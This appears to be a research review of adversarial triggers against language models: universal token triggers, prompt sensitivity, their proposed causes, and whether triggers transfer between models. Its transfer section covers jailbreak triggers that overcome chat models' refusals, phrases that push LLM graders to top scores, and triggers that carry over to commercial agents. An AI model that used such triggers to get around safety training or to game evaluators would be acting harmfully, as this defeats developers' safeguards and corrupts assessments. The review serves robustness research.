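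This experiment did not include a search for damaging words, and the prompted and trained classifiers used different models. The trained classifiers had also learned to recognise mathematics from school word problems, but the test used competition problems. Still, Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the failure. A trained layer can learn to rely on words that happen to separate the classes in its training data, and programming words in a mathematics problem then push it towards the wrong class.

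### Ordinary prompt changes in 50 models

In the largest recent study of prompt sensitivity, Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on harmless changes to templates. Four factors were associated with a lower IPS, meaning steadier word effects across templates: supervised fine-tuning, more parameters, a dense architecture and demonstrations in the prompt. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some.) Mixture-of-experts models still had a higher IPS than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters.

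Here, "supervised fine-tuning" means instruction or chat training. The comparison is between base models and versions trained this way, and all of them received prompts. The result therefore suggests that general training in following instructions makes a prompted model less sensitive, but it provides no evidence about models fine-tuned for one task.

Demonstrations lowered sensitivity in every model tested, and for most models the first demonstration made the largest difference. Demonstrations can therefore protect a model against harmless layout changes, although an attacker can also exploit the demonstrations. All four factors mainly stabilized the effects of small groups of words, which were already the most stable. The effects of large groups remained highly unstable. Similar patterns appeared on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions.

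Evidence on how instruction training affects sensitivity is less consistent for changes chosen to cause errors. Zhu and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B withstood adversarial prompts better than the base model on two tasks. But *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that Llama-2 chat models were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than base models, and that further fine-tuning often made models more sensitive. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports large performance losses for both T5 and its instruction-trained version, Flan-T5, and suggests that instruction training can make a model easier to attack. The results may differ partly because Zhu and colleagues altered the instructions, which chat models are trained to interpret, while the T5 attacks altered words in the input.

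Differences between separately trained models are hard to interpret. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that lower sensitivity in a fine-tuned model doesn't by itself show what fine-tuning changed. It tests the same model before and after training on one task, which is a better design for this question. However, it uses a fixed set of paraphrased instructions and no triggers found by search.

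### Who did worse, and against what

| Study | What it compared | Where the altered text came from | Which did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Prompt-based and ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large | Searches on the pre-trained model, with a different objective for each kind | Prompt-based |
| Nookala and colleagues | Prompt-based and ordinary fine-tuning of ALBERT | A stored set made largely against fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa | Prompt-based with one template, narrowly; ordinary fine-tuning on the full training set when the prompt-based method used several templates or unlabelled text |
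| Raman and colleagues | Prompt-based and ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base | A new search on each finished classifier | Ordinary |
| Wang and colleagues (*DecodingTrust*) | Frozen GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best fine-tuned model | The same stored set | Fine-tuned, by loss of accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompted GPT-5, and classifiers trained on a frozen Qwen3 | Rewrites by GPT-4o, without a search | Trained classifiers |
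| Qin and colleagues | Base and instruction-trained models, all prompted | Small changes to templates, without a search | Base models |

None of these studies compares a frozen model with a fine-tuned copy of itself under the same adaptive search, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. Whether prompted models are more or less sensitive than fine-tuned ones is therefore unproven. The evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that triggers found on a public pre-trained model can survive prompt-based fine-tuning, while ordinary fine-tuning often disables them.

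### An experiment that would isolate prompting

A fair test would start with one open-weight model and make several versions of it for the same task.

| Version | Weights | Template | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Unchanged | Yes | Original |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Trained | Yes | Original |
| Mixed | Trained | Yes | New |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained | No | New |

Each version differs from the next in one respect. The step from the frozen version to prompt-based fine-tuning shows the effect of training the weights, the step to the mixed version shows the effect of the new layer, and the last step shows the effect of the template. Another frozen version, with demonstrations drawn from the examples used to train the trained versions, would show the effect of in-context learning.

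The search has to pursue the same goal on every version. A suitable one is the margin between the correct label $y$ and the strongest wrong label:

$$m(x,t) = \log p(y \mid x,t) - \max_{y' \neq y} \log p(y' \mid x,t)$$

The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so a negative margin means the answer is wrong. A frozen model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary and a classifier over only a few labels, but the subtraction removes this difference. The trigger should have the same length and the same position relative to the input text for each model, and every trigger search should get the same number of model runs.

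Each trigger then needs testing on every version, not only the one where the search found it. The following success rates are invented to show why.

| Trigger found on | Success on the frozen version | Success on the ordinary fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | 50% | 10% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned version | 15% | 60% |

Someone who searched for triggers only on the frozen version would see rates of 50% for that version and 10% for the fine-tuned one, and conclude that prompting makes a model five times as sensitive. Searching separately on each version gives 50% and 60%, which makes the fine-tuned version slightly more sensitive. Xu and colleagues' experiment resembles the first row.

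The models being compared also need equal clean accuracy, because more of a weaker model's correct answers may be close to guesses. Testing only inputs that every model answers correctly only partly solves this, since the weaker model may still be less confident in those answers. Raman and colleagues used a better method, training both kinds of classifier on different amounts of data and comparing robustness at equal clean accuracy. A frozen model can't learn from more data, so the experimenter would have to stop training the other models when they reach its clean accuracy.

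The experiment also needs the usual random-word control, and several templates, training runs and searches per version. Prompted answers that match none of the labels need a separate count, because the margin does not reflect them. Raman and colleagues needed about a day on one graphics processor for each of their attacks, which run a new search for every text. A universal search runs only once per version, so computing time is unlikely to be the reason no one has done this on a small open model.

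## Why can so few tokens have so large an effect?

Five tokens can change a model's classification of a whole review, and no complete explanation exists. Some proposed explanations concern the origin of the weakness, such as flaws in the training text, while others describe what happens inside the model when the prompt contains a trigger. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small models, and much of it concerns ordinary rewordings rather than triggers found by search.

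### Leftovers from web pages

Many of the triggers that Xu and colleagues found on RoBERTa-large looked like fragments of web pages, such as video-player controls, share buttons and pieces of page code. They suggest that imperfect cleaning left these fragments in the web text in RoBERTa's training data, and that the model learned misleading associations with them. They don't describe the mechanism, but one possibility is that the text after a button label often has nothing to do with the text before it, so the model learned to give less weight to earlier text after such a label, which would hurt its performance on almost any task.

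The triggers' resemblance to web page code doesn't by itself prove that leftover page code in the training text causes their effect. A vocabulary built from web text contains many page-code tokens, so a search could return some by chance, and Xu and colleagues did not count how often they appear among candidates that failed. Two or three of their 18 triggers contain no obvious page element. The triggers also had some effect on BERT-large, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, so leftover page code is unlikely to be the whole cause. A proper test would be to train two copies of a model, one on cleaned text and one on uncleaned text, and search for triggers on both.

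Xu and colleagues also plotted the model's internal vector at the blank, reduced from 1,024 dimensions to two. Their triggers usually shifted the vector clearly, though less than backdoor triggers did. The plots show where the damage appears but can't identify its cause, because a prompted classifier computes its answer from this vector, so anything that changes the answer has to move it.

### Does a trigger carry a meaning?

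A string that is gibberish to people might still mean something to a model. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) proposed that a trigger's vector approximates the region where the model represents the target text. The model would then continue as if it had read a meaningful sentence.

They tested this on the smallest GPT-2, using the trigger with which Wallace and colleagues had elicited racist text. For the trigger and several groups of sentences, they averaged the final-layer vectors of all tokens, then reduced the dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbours together. The trigger was close to racist text, including text not used in the search for the trigger, and further from sentences on other subjects. Two more triggers, for flat-Earth and anti-vaccination text, were also near their targets.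 But they were close to sentences arguing the opposite as well, and the model sometimes generated the opposite view, so these two triggers seem to have captured the topic more than the opinion.

This is an early hypothesis, based on three triggers and one small model. UMAP can distort distances, and Subhash and colleagues, who found two other methods less useful, warn that it may give an incomplete picture. The test is also partly circular, because GPT-2 predicts the next token from its final-layer vectors and the search chose tokens that made the target text likely. Any successful trigger might therefore end up near similar text in the final layer, regardless of how it worked.

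Later studies give the idea mixed support. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared human-written prompts for retrieving facts with five-token prompts found by search. On OPT-1.3b, the searched prompts gave the right answer 46% of the time and the human ones 29%. The two kinds of prompt activated largely different units inside the network, even when they led to similar outputs. Human prompts with similar embeddings tended to produce the same answers (a correlation of 0.58), but this relationship was much weaker between human and searched prompts (0.18). This counts against the simple explanation that a searched prompt works because it lies near ordinary text with the same meaning. The two kinds of prompt could still converge by the final layer, where Subhash and colleagues looked.

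*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) found that many natural prompts have unintelligible counterparts that elicit similar behaviour. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) examined such prompts token by token. Its main experiment used 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each of which produced exactly the same continuation as a natural text.

Rakotonirina and colleagues found that about a fifth of the tokens in the prompts they studied could be deleted without changing the effect. Others were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace, or keywords, which could be replaced only by a few tokens, often with related meanings. The last token could almost never be replaced, and it usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation. After the useless tokens were deleted, shuffling the rest destroyed the effect, even with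 the last token left in place.

Rakotonirina and colleagues found much the same in natural prompts, where they could delete 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation. If most tokens matter little and a few matter a great deal, an attacker has to influence only those few. The importance of the last token may also help explain why Wu and colleagues' suffixes did more damage than their prefixes. But the prompts in the deletion experiments made up the whole input, whereas a trigger is added to other text that also affects the output.

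Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence that unreadable text can carry meaning in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for garbled versions of sentences that two models could turn back into the originals, then had five other models answer questions about the garbled versions.

| Version of the text | Accuracy on questions about invented entities | Accuracy on simple mathematics problems |
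|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Words shuffled, special characters inserted | 54% | 27% |

The models seem to have picked out the useful words and ignored much of the noise. The garbled strings still contained words from the originals, and the method worked much less well when Duan and colleagues excluded those words. Their search also aimed to preserve a meaning, unlike a search for tokens that cause errors. The experiment shows that a trigger could work by carrying a hidden meaning, but not that typical triggers do.

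### How a small push becomes a large change

Another approach sets meaning aside and asks how far the output can move when the prompt changes. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared two prompts with the same meaning by their internal vectors at some layer, $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$. They used a Taylor expansion, as the trigger searches do, and kept only the linear term:

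$$\ell(\mathbf{h}_1) - \ell(\mathbf{h}_0) \approx \mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0)$$

Here $\ell(\mathbf{h})$ is the log-probability of a particular next token, usually the correct answer, and $\mathbf{g}$ is its gradient at $\mathbf{h}_0$, or how strongly it responds to a small movement in each direction. A product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which gives the bound:

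$$|\ell(\mathbf{h}_1) - \ell(\mathbf{h}_0)| \le \|\mathbf{g}\| \, \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|$$

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the vectors are 20 apart, the log-probability can change by at most 2, which is a factor of about 7.4 in the probability. It changes that much only if the vector moves directly along the gradient. To a first approximation, a movement of the same length at right angles to the gradient doesn't change the log-probability.

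The simplest reason why a searched trigger does more damage than random tokens may be that its tokens all push in the same direction. Suppose that each token's effect on the log-probability is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and that the effects of several tokens add up. The most harmful of 50,000 tokens would then have an effect of about 4.3 standard deviations, and five tokens chosen this way would have a total effect of about 21. The effects of five random tokens would partly cancel out, typically leaving a combined effect of about 2.2 standard deviations. Real effects aren't independent or additive, but the example shows how a search can turn many small sensitivities into a large change even if no single token is special.

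Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters on ordinary prompt changes, including 12 question templates, but not on searched triggers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors of equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier that they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive because the models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them.

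That comparison is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu rescaled every vector to length one before measuring distances. They can't have done so for the language models, where the distance is 70, because two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart. Vectors in language models often grow longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even if the angle stays the same. A high bound also shows only that a large change is possible, and the linear approximation may be poor over a distance of 70.

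Copying one prompt's internal vector into the model's run on the other prompt reduced the gap in log-probability between them. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap fell from 2.49 without copying to 1.66 when the vector was copied a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three-quarters of the way through. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models. So the difference between prompts reaches the answer partly through these vectors. But copying would be expected to make the two runs more alike whether or not the vectors' spreading apart is what makes models sensitive.

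In nine of the 11 models, the few fixed words of the template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. Part of this may be harmless, since instructing the model to answer with a letter can raise the scores of all the answer letters together without changing which one is highest.

### Words that act in combination

The effect of a word often depends on the words around it. Qin and colleagues measure this by splitting a model's score into the effects of individual words and of groups of words. They call the number of words in a group its order.

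Their example of a combined meaning is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose a text says that someone is "not [a] green hand", and the correct answer is "experienced". With invented numbers, the log-odds of that answer might break down as follows:

| Group of words | Order | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "green" | 1 | −0.5 |
| "green", "hand" | 2 | −1.5 |
| "not", "green", "hand" | 3 | +3.5 |
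| All other groups | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Total | | +1.5 |

The total of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 82%. If a slightly different template weakens the three-word effect from 3.5 to 1.5, the total falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the answer flips. Weakening the effect of "green" by the same proportion would leave the answer unchanged.

Qin and colleagues found this kind of fragility in real models. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed between two templates, but the joint effect of "NOT", "dogs", "lay" and "eggs" changed sign. The factors that lowered IPS mainly stabilized the effects of small groups of words and left those of large groups unstable. In the example, such a factor would make the −0.5 more stable but do little to stabilize the +3.5, on which the right answer depends.

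Some of the instability may come from how the effects are calculated. The effect of one word is the difference between two scores, while the effect of ten words combines 1,024 scores. If a new template shifts each score partly at random, those shifts accumulate, and the effects of large groups will look less stable even if the model handles every masked text equally well.

The study changed templates, not triggers, so applying its findings to triggers is an inference. Combinations of tokens clearly matter for at least one trigger, Wallace and colleagues' GPT-2 trigger, whose most suggestive token had almost no effect alone. A universal trigger also has to work on many inputs, so it can't rely on particular words in one review. Its effect probably comes mostly from how its tokens combine with each other or with the template.

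### Tokens the model barely saw in training

Developers usually build a model's tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text, so the vocabulary can include tokens that almost never occur in the model's training data. The model has little chance to learn what to do with these tokens, and in many models training shrinks their embeddings towards zero. Prompts containing such tokens, sometimes called glitch tokens, can produce garbled or invented output.

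Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find under-trained tokens by looking for suspicious embeddings and then checking whether the model can repeat each token when a prompt strongly encourages it to. This method typically confirms 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained. On OLMo, whose training data is public, the embedding measures correlated closely with how often each token appeared in training.

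Differences between models support Land and Bartolo's account of the cause. Pythia-6.7B was trained on the same dataset used to build its tokenizer, and they confirmed only 14 such tokens in it. OLMo has nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had 178.

These tokens can explain only some triggers. Many of the single words that misled models in 2019 were common English words, and CatAttack's additions were ordinary sentences. If the web fragments in Xu and colleagues' triggers work because they were common in the training data, they can't also be tokens that were rare in it. Rare tokens can't account for much of the damage from random text either. If they make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, only 0.5% to 5% of random five-token strings would contain at least one. A search could select them far more often, but Land and Bartolo did not test triggers found by search.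 For models with public training data, researchers could settle the matter by counting how often each trigger token occurs in that data.

### Which explanations can be true together?

The local analysis and the interaction account are compatible with all the others because they describe how a trigger's effect spreads through the model, whatever its origin. For example, a web fragment could push the internal vector in a harmful direction by disrupting a combination of words. Different triggers may have different origins, but for any one token, frequent appearance in page code and near-absence from the training data are competing explanations.

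The explanations also lead to different expectations about larger models, though these are inferences and not results.

| Explanation | What should weaken triggers | What to expect as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Web leftovers | Cleaner training text | No clear change if the training text stays the same |
| Hidden meaning | Training the model to disregard meaning in garbled text | Equal or stronger effects, if larger models understand such text better |
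| Unstable combinations | Training that steadies the effects of large groups of words | Weaker effects from triggers that act through few words, less change for the rest |
| Rarely trained tokens | A tokenizer built from the model's training text | No consistent change |

Some evidence supports the expectation that larger models pick up more hidden meaning. In Duan and colleagues' test with invented entities, Llama-3-8B answered 63% of questions about garbled text correctly, and the 70-billion-parameter version answered 93%. However, Qin and colleagues found that larger models in the same series were less sensitive to template changes. Larger models could therefore be less sensitive to meaningless changes but more responsive to triggers that carry meaning.

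Model size had no consistent effect on the number of rarely trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama-2-7B and 32 in the 70-billion-parameter version, but 556 in Llama-3-8B and 462 in the larger Llama 3 model. In Gemma, they confirmed 3,161 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 800 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

The Pythia models would suit a direct comparison because they come in many sizes with the same training data and public token counts. Running the same trigger search on each size would show whether triggers weaken as models grow, and whether the remaining ones contain web fragments, meaningful keywords or rare tokens.

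## Does a trigger found on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't run a search on a closed model can find a trigger on an open model and try it on the closed one. Whether triggers transfer can also help show where the weakness comes from. A trigger should be more likely to transfer if it exploits something many models share, such as web page code in their training text, than if it exploits a quirk of one model's weights. In published tests, some triggers have transferred and others have not.

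### How to read a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each source model and a column for each target model. Each cell gives the change in the target's result compared with the same inputs without a trigger. If $a_j$ is the clean accuracy of target $j$, and $a_j(t_i)$ is its accuracy with the trigger from source $i$, the cell is

$$T_{ij} = a_j(t_i) - a_j$$

The diagonal shows what each trigger does to the model on which the search found it. The numbers in this example are invented.

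| Trigger found on | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −40 | −22 | −3 |
| Model B | −12 | −35 | −2 |
| Model C | −5 | −6 | −8 |
| Random tokens | −6 | −10 | −2 |

Model A's trigger lowers model B's score by 22 points, but random tokens lower it by 10, so only 12 of the 22 points are evidence of transfer. On A itself, the trigger lowers the score by 34 points more than random tokens do, so about a third of its effect carries over to B. Model C's trigger does little to A and B, but it barely works on C either, so it had little effect to transfer. Transfer can also be asymmetric, and here A's trigger hurts B more than B's trigger hurts A.

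A trigger moves between models as text. If the target model has a different tokenizer, it may split a five-token trigger into eight tokens, and the search that found the trigger did not use those tokens' embeddings.

### Models that learned from the same data

Wallace and colleagues reported that triggers transferred between models on every task they considered. For the sentence pairs in SNLI, they searched for trigger words using two models together and then tried the words on a third. On entailment pairs, the third model lost 90.3 points of accuracy on average, slightly more than the two source models (88.7 and 89.0).

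All three models had learned from the same dataset, which contains accidental clues to the answers. Some words in the second sentence go with one label much more often than with the others, and the trigger words ranked high on this measure. Wallace and colleagues also added the words most strongly associated with contradiction, without running the search. Three of these words cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%. The near-perfect transfer therefore mostly shows that the three models had learned the same shortcut.

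Transfer was weaker in reading comprehension, where the trigger had to make the model give a fixed answer. On "who", "when" and "where" questions, triggers found on one model produced that answer 46% of the time on the same model, but only 15% on average on three others. Searching on two copies of the source model, trained from different random seeds, produced triggers that were less effective on the source (39%) and more effective on the other models (21%), so part of the original triggers' strength had come from fitting one copy.

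Removing tokens from a trigger always weakened it on the source model but sometimes strengthened it on a target model. On one target, shortening the original "when" trigger raised its success rate from 31% to 43%. But the team chose which tokens to remove by querying that target, so the higher rate does not measure transfer alone.

The trigger found on the smaller version of GPT-2 worked almost as well on a larger version with 345 million parameters. Explicitly racist statements appeared in 58% of the larger model's samples, compared with 63% of the smaller model's.

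### From RoBERTa to BERT

Xu and colleagues found triggers on RoBERTa-large and tested them on BERT-large classifiers trained with prompt-based fine-tuning. One kind of trigger was meant for any template, and the other was matched to whether the blank comes before or after the text. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks. As in their other results, an attack succeeds if any of three triggers changes a correct answer.

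| Triggers | RoBERTa-large (source) | BERT-large (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Three tokens, any template | 29.3% | 29.8% |
| Three tokens, matched to the template | 36.0% | 38.7% |
| Five tokens, any template | 48.4% | 33.3% |
| Five tokens, matched to the template | 49.9% | 41.3% |

The five-token triggers became less effective when moved to the other model, but the three-token triggers did not. A longer trigger gives the search more freedom to fit the source model, and that extra fit doesn't seem to transfer. For the matched five-token triggers, the success rate on BERT-large ranged from 18.6% on IMDB film reviews to 49.4% on SST-2. The IMDB average is not very informative because the results varied widely across the four templates (a standard deviation of 28.2 points).

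Xu and colleagues didn't test random words on BERT-large. If random words did as much damage there as on RoBERTa-large (17.7%), the matched five-token triggers would keep about three-quarters of their advantage over random words. If random words did more damage on BERT-large, the triggers would keep less of that advantage.

In later work with more fluent triggers, Xu and Wang reported transfer from RoBERTa-large to BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

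### One suffix on three small prompted models

Soor and colleagues tested transfer between frozen models, whereas none of those classifiers was frozen. They used the suffixes they had found by searching over mixtures of tokens. They describe using each of three models in turn as the source, but they report results for only one, Qwen2-1.5B. The targets were Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion).

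The search used all five tasks at once, so these results do not test the suffix on unseen tasks. The tasks, each with two possible answers, were SST-2, RTE, BoolQ, MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and PIQA (everyday physics). Each cell gives clean accuracy, followed by the change in percentage points with the four-token suffix.

| Task | Qwen2 (source), zero-shot | Phi-1.5, zero-shot | TinyLlama, zero-shot | Qwen2 (source), four-shot | Phi-1.5, four-shot | TinyLlama, four-shot |
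|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91% (−17.2) | 71% (−28.9) | 45% (−2.3) | 76% (−29.8) | 73% (−23.8) | 86% (−7.1) |
| RTE | 83% (−5.5) | 57% (−14.1) | 57% (−9.4) | 83% (−17.9) | 53% (−3.6) | 52% (−5.2) |
| MRPC | 77% (−28.1) | 73% (−45.3) | 73% (−40.6) | 79% (−37.3) | 69% (0.0) | 69% (−38.5) |
| BoolQ | 74% (−16.4) | 69% (−0.8) | 49% (−14.1) | 68% (−29.8) | 71% (−7.9) | 41% (−7.1) |
| PIQA | 64% (−6.3) | 48% (−0.8) | 55% (−3.1) | 65% (−8.3) | 48% (−0.8) | 48% (−2.8) |

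Without demonstrations, the average loss was about as large on the target models as on the source, at 14.7 points on the source, 18.0 on Phi-1.5 and 13.9 on TinyLlama. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the targets were close to guessing on many of these tasks even without a suffix and had little accuracy to lose.

The largest losses, on MRPC, are also the most doubtful. Most pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" scores well above 50%. Both targets scored 73% without demonstrations and 69% with four, as they would if both always answered "yes". With the suffix, Phi-1.5's zero-shot score fell from 73% to about 27%. The two scores add up to about 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no". Its RTE scores, 57% without the suffix and 43% with it, also add up to 100%. The suffix did change the output,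 but these results don't show that it damaged an ability to compare sentences.

The results for different suffix lengths also support this reading. On four of the five zero-shot tasks, Phi-1.5 lost exactly the same number of points with suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens. Three different strings are unlikely to cause the same number of errors by confusing the model on individual questions, but they could easily push it to the same fixed answer.

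The clearest evidence of transfer comes from film reviews, where Phi-1.5 had real skill and lost 22 to 29 points in every setting. It lost only 3 to 12 points with suffixes that the team found on Qwen2 using three older methods, so an arbitrary odd suffix would probably not have caused as large a loss. On BoolQ, the other task on which Phi-1.5 may have had some skill, the loss ranged from 0.8 to 14.1 points.

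TinyLlama was well above chance in only one case, on film reviews (SST-2) with four demonstrations. It lost 7.1 points there, compared with 22 points with a suffix from the team's version of the Wallace search. Even this result is uncertain, because TinyLlama's four-shot accuracy losses on SST-2 are identical to its losses on BoolQ at all three suffix lengths, and the same is true of Qwen2. Two of TinyLlama's calibrated scores also match, which suggests a copying error in the results.

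Soor and colleagues conclude that demonstrations partly protect models from the suffix. With demonstrations, the average loss on the targets fell to 7.2 points on Phi-1.5 and 12.1 on TinyLlama. But Qwen2 lost more with demonstrations than without them on all five tasks, 24.6 points on average. The calibrated scores don't resolve this, because the paper treats a rise in them as a sign of a successful attack in one place and a fall as the sign in another.

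### From a small grader to larger ones

Some triggers have also carried over to much larger prompted models. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that raise the score a model gives to a text. They searched on FlanT5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, using only 40 summaries or 24 dialogue replies. They then appended the phrases to new texts and had Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 grade them. The phrases could make all three models give the maximum score regardless of the text's quality.

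The attack worked much less well when the grader had to choose the better of two texts, and the phrases raised the ratings only slightly even on FlanT5-XL, the model they were found on. Triggers from the same source model can therefore transfer well for one kind of question and hardly work for another.

Attacks that alter the instruction, rather than add triggers, transferred weakly and inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues tested the instructions that most damaged one model's performance on other models. The average performance loss was small compared with the loss on the source model, and the results usually varied by more than that average. Some altered prompts even improved the target model's performance. Part of the gap is expected, because a prompt chosen for being the worst on one model will usually do less damage to another. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) similarly reports that rewritten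 sentences fooled BERT-based classifiers less often than they fooled GPT-3.5.

### Poor transfer among 13 chat models

The largest test of transfer found little of it. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) studied triggers meant to make chat models comply with requests they should refuse, rather than to lower accuracy. They tested 13 open models and subtracted each model's success rate without a trigger from its rate with one. For each model or group of models used to find triggers, they ran three separate searches and averaged the results. They counted any negative change as zero, which can only make transfer look stronger.

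Triggers from the sources recommended in earlier work transferred to a few models and failed on others. The type of safety training made a large difference. Transfer was especially poor to the six models trained on preferences, meaning comparisons between better and worse answers, and the average change was zero for three of them. Models whose safety training consisted only of imitating good answers were more vulnerable, both to transferred triggers and to triggers found on the models themselves.

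Triggers didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But triggers found on the larger model raised the success rate on that same model by only 4 percentage points on average, so testing them on the smaller model reveals little about transfer. Testing the smaller model's triggers on the larger one mainly shows that the larger model is hard to attack by this method at all.

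Meade and colleagues conclude that one widely used search method seldom finds triggers that work on most other models, but they don't claim that transferable triggers are impossible. They also reproduced an earlier finding of transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They draw no firm conclusions from either result because OpenAI may have added filters or fixes that outsiders can't see.

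### The same recipe with a different seed

Differences in data, tokenizer and training complicate comparisons between real language models. Anwar and colleagues removed these differences by training copies of the same transformer on the same linear-regression task, changing only the random seed. They altered the features of three examples in a prompt so that one copy would predict a chosen wrong number, then gave the altered prompt to another copy.

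The attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers and progressively worse between deeper ones. Across sizes, attacks transferred fairly well among small and medium models, but those from large models transferred poorly to all other sizes. The deeper copies were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that they may have learned different ways of solving the same problem, although the experiment can't identify those ways.

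They measured the distance between the prediction and the attacker's chosen number, which is a demanding test. Suppose the right answer is 2 and the attacker wants −5. If the altered prompt makes the target model predict 6, the prediction is badly wrong, but the attack still fails by this measure, with a squared error of 121.

Another of their experiments shows that an attack can cause errors on a different model without controlling its output. They attacked full transformers using the formula that gives complete control over a simplified one-layer transformer. The predictions moved well away from the right answer but didn't land near the one the attacker had chosen.

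### Why the results differ

| Test | What the trigger had to do | What source and target had in common | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, sentence pairs | Cause wrong labels | Task data | As strong as on the source |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-2 | Produce one kind of text | Design, tokenizer and training data | Almost as strong |
| Xu and colleagues | Cause wrong labels | Task data and some pre-training text | Somewhat weaker with five tokens, no weaker with three |
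| Raina and colleagues | Produce a top score | Grading task | Strong for single scores |
| Soor and colleagues | Cause wrong labels | Tasks | Clear for one target on film reviews, otherwise doubtful |
| Meade and colleagues, two sizes of Llama 2 | Overcome a refusal | Design, tokenizer and type of safety training | No reliable transfer |
| Anwar and colleagues, deeper models | Produce an exact number | Everything except the random seed | Weak |

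The attack's goal explains part of the pattern. On a balanced two-way task, a trigger that merely confuses the target model will make it wrong about half the time, which can count as successful transfer. But such a trigger will almost never make the model output one particular number.

But some triggers with specific goals did transfer. In Wallace and colleagues' reading-comprehension test, the trigger contained the desired answer, and the target model only had to select it. The grading phrases pushed every text towards the same end of a short scale. Many models may produce such outputs easily, whereas producing an exact number depends on the details of one model's computation. Refusals are harder to overcome because developers train chat models specifically to resist such attempts.

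Shared training data clearly helps a trigger transfer when the data contains a shortcut that every model learns, but it isn't enough on its own, as the regression models show. A trigger can also transfer between models with different tokenizers, such as BERT and RoBERTa.

Model size has no consistent effect across these studies. Transfer got worse as the regression models got deeper, but phrases found using a grader with 3 billion parameters worked on the much larger GPT-3.5. The two results differ in so many other ways that neither isolates the effect of size.

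The two papers' different measures exaggerate the contrast between "strong" and "poor" transfer. Xu and colleagues gave an attacker three tries on each input, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three triggers. Averaging could have lowered Xu and colleagues' 41.3% to as little as 13.8%.

### Current models

*SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that use outside tools, reports that some triggers found on open models still work on two recent commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5. Researchers have also looked inside models for the causes of transfer. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, link it to the directions in which a trigger shifts a model's internal vectors.

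For harmless tasks, no published test from 2026 appears to have taken a trigger found by search on one current model and tried it on another. Wu and colleagues could have run a small version of this test with their 24 triggers, four models and nine benchmarks, but they tried each trigger only on the model they had selected it for. Their triggers made one model give very short replies and another wander off the task. This difference might suggest that the triggers exploit something particular to each model, but it doesn't rule out transfer, because the same trigger could ruin two models' scores by causing a different kind of failure in each.

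## What have the transfer tests left out?

Many things besides the model can change between the search for a trigger and its use. An application may put the trigger in a different place, change the wording around the input, add demonstrations, or switch to a new version of the same model. Most studies tested only a few of these changes.

The table below includes two studies not yet discussed. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For each of nine datasets, they searched for one suffix, then tested it on new documents and on the other datasets, each of which asked a different question. Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested stored altered texts on successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen models.

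"Yes" means a study deliberately changed something while keeping the trigger or altered text the same. "Partly" means it covered the change only in part, or did not clearly separate it from the search. A change in model size counts only if the models belong to the same family.

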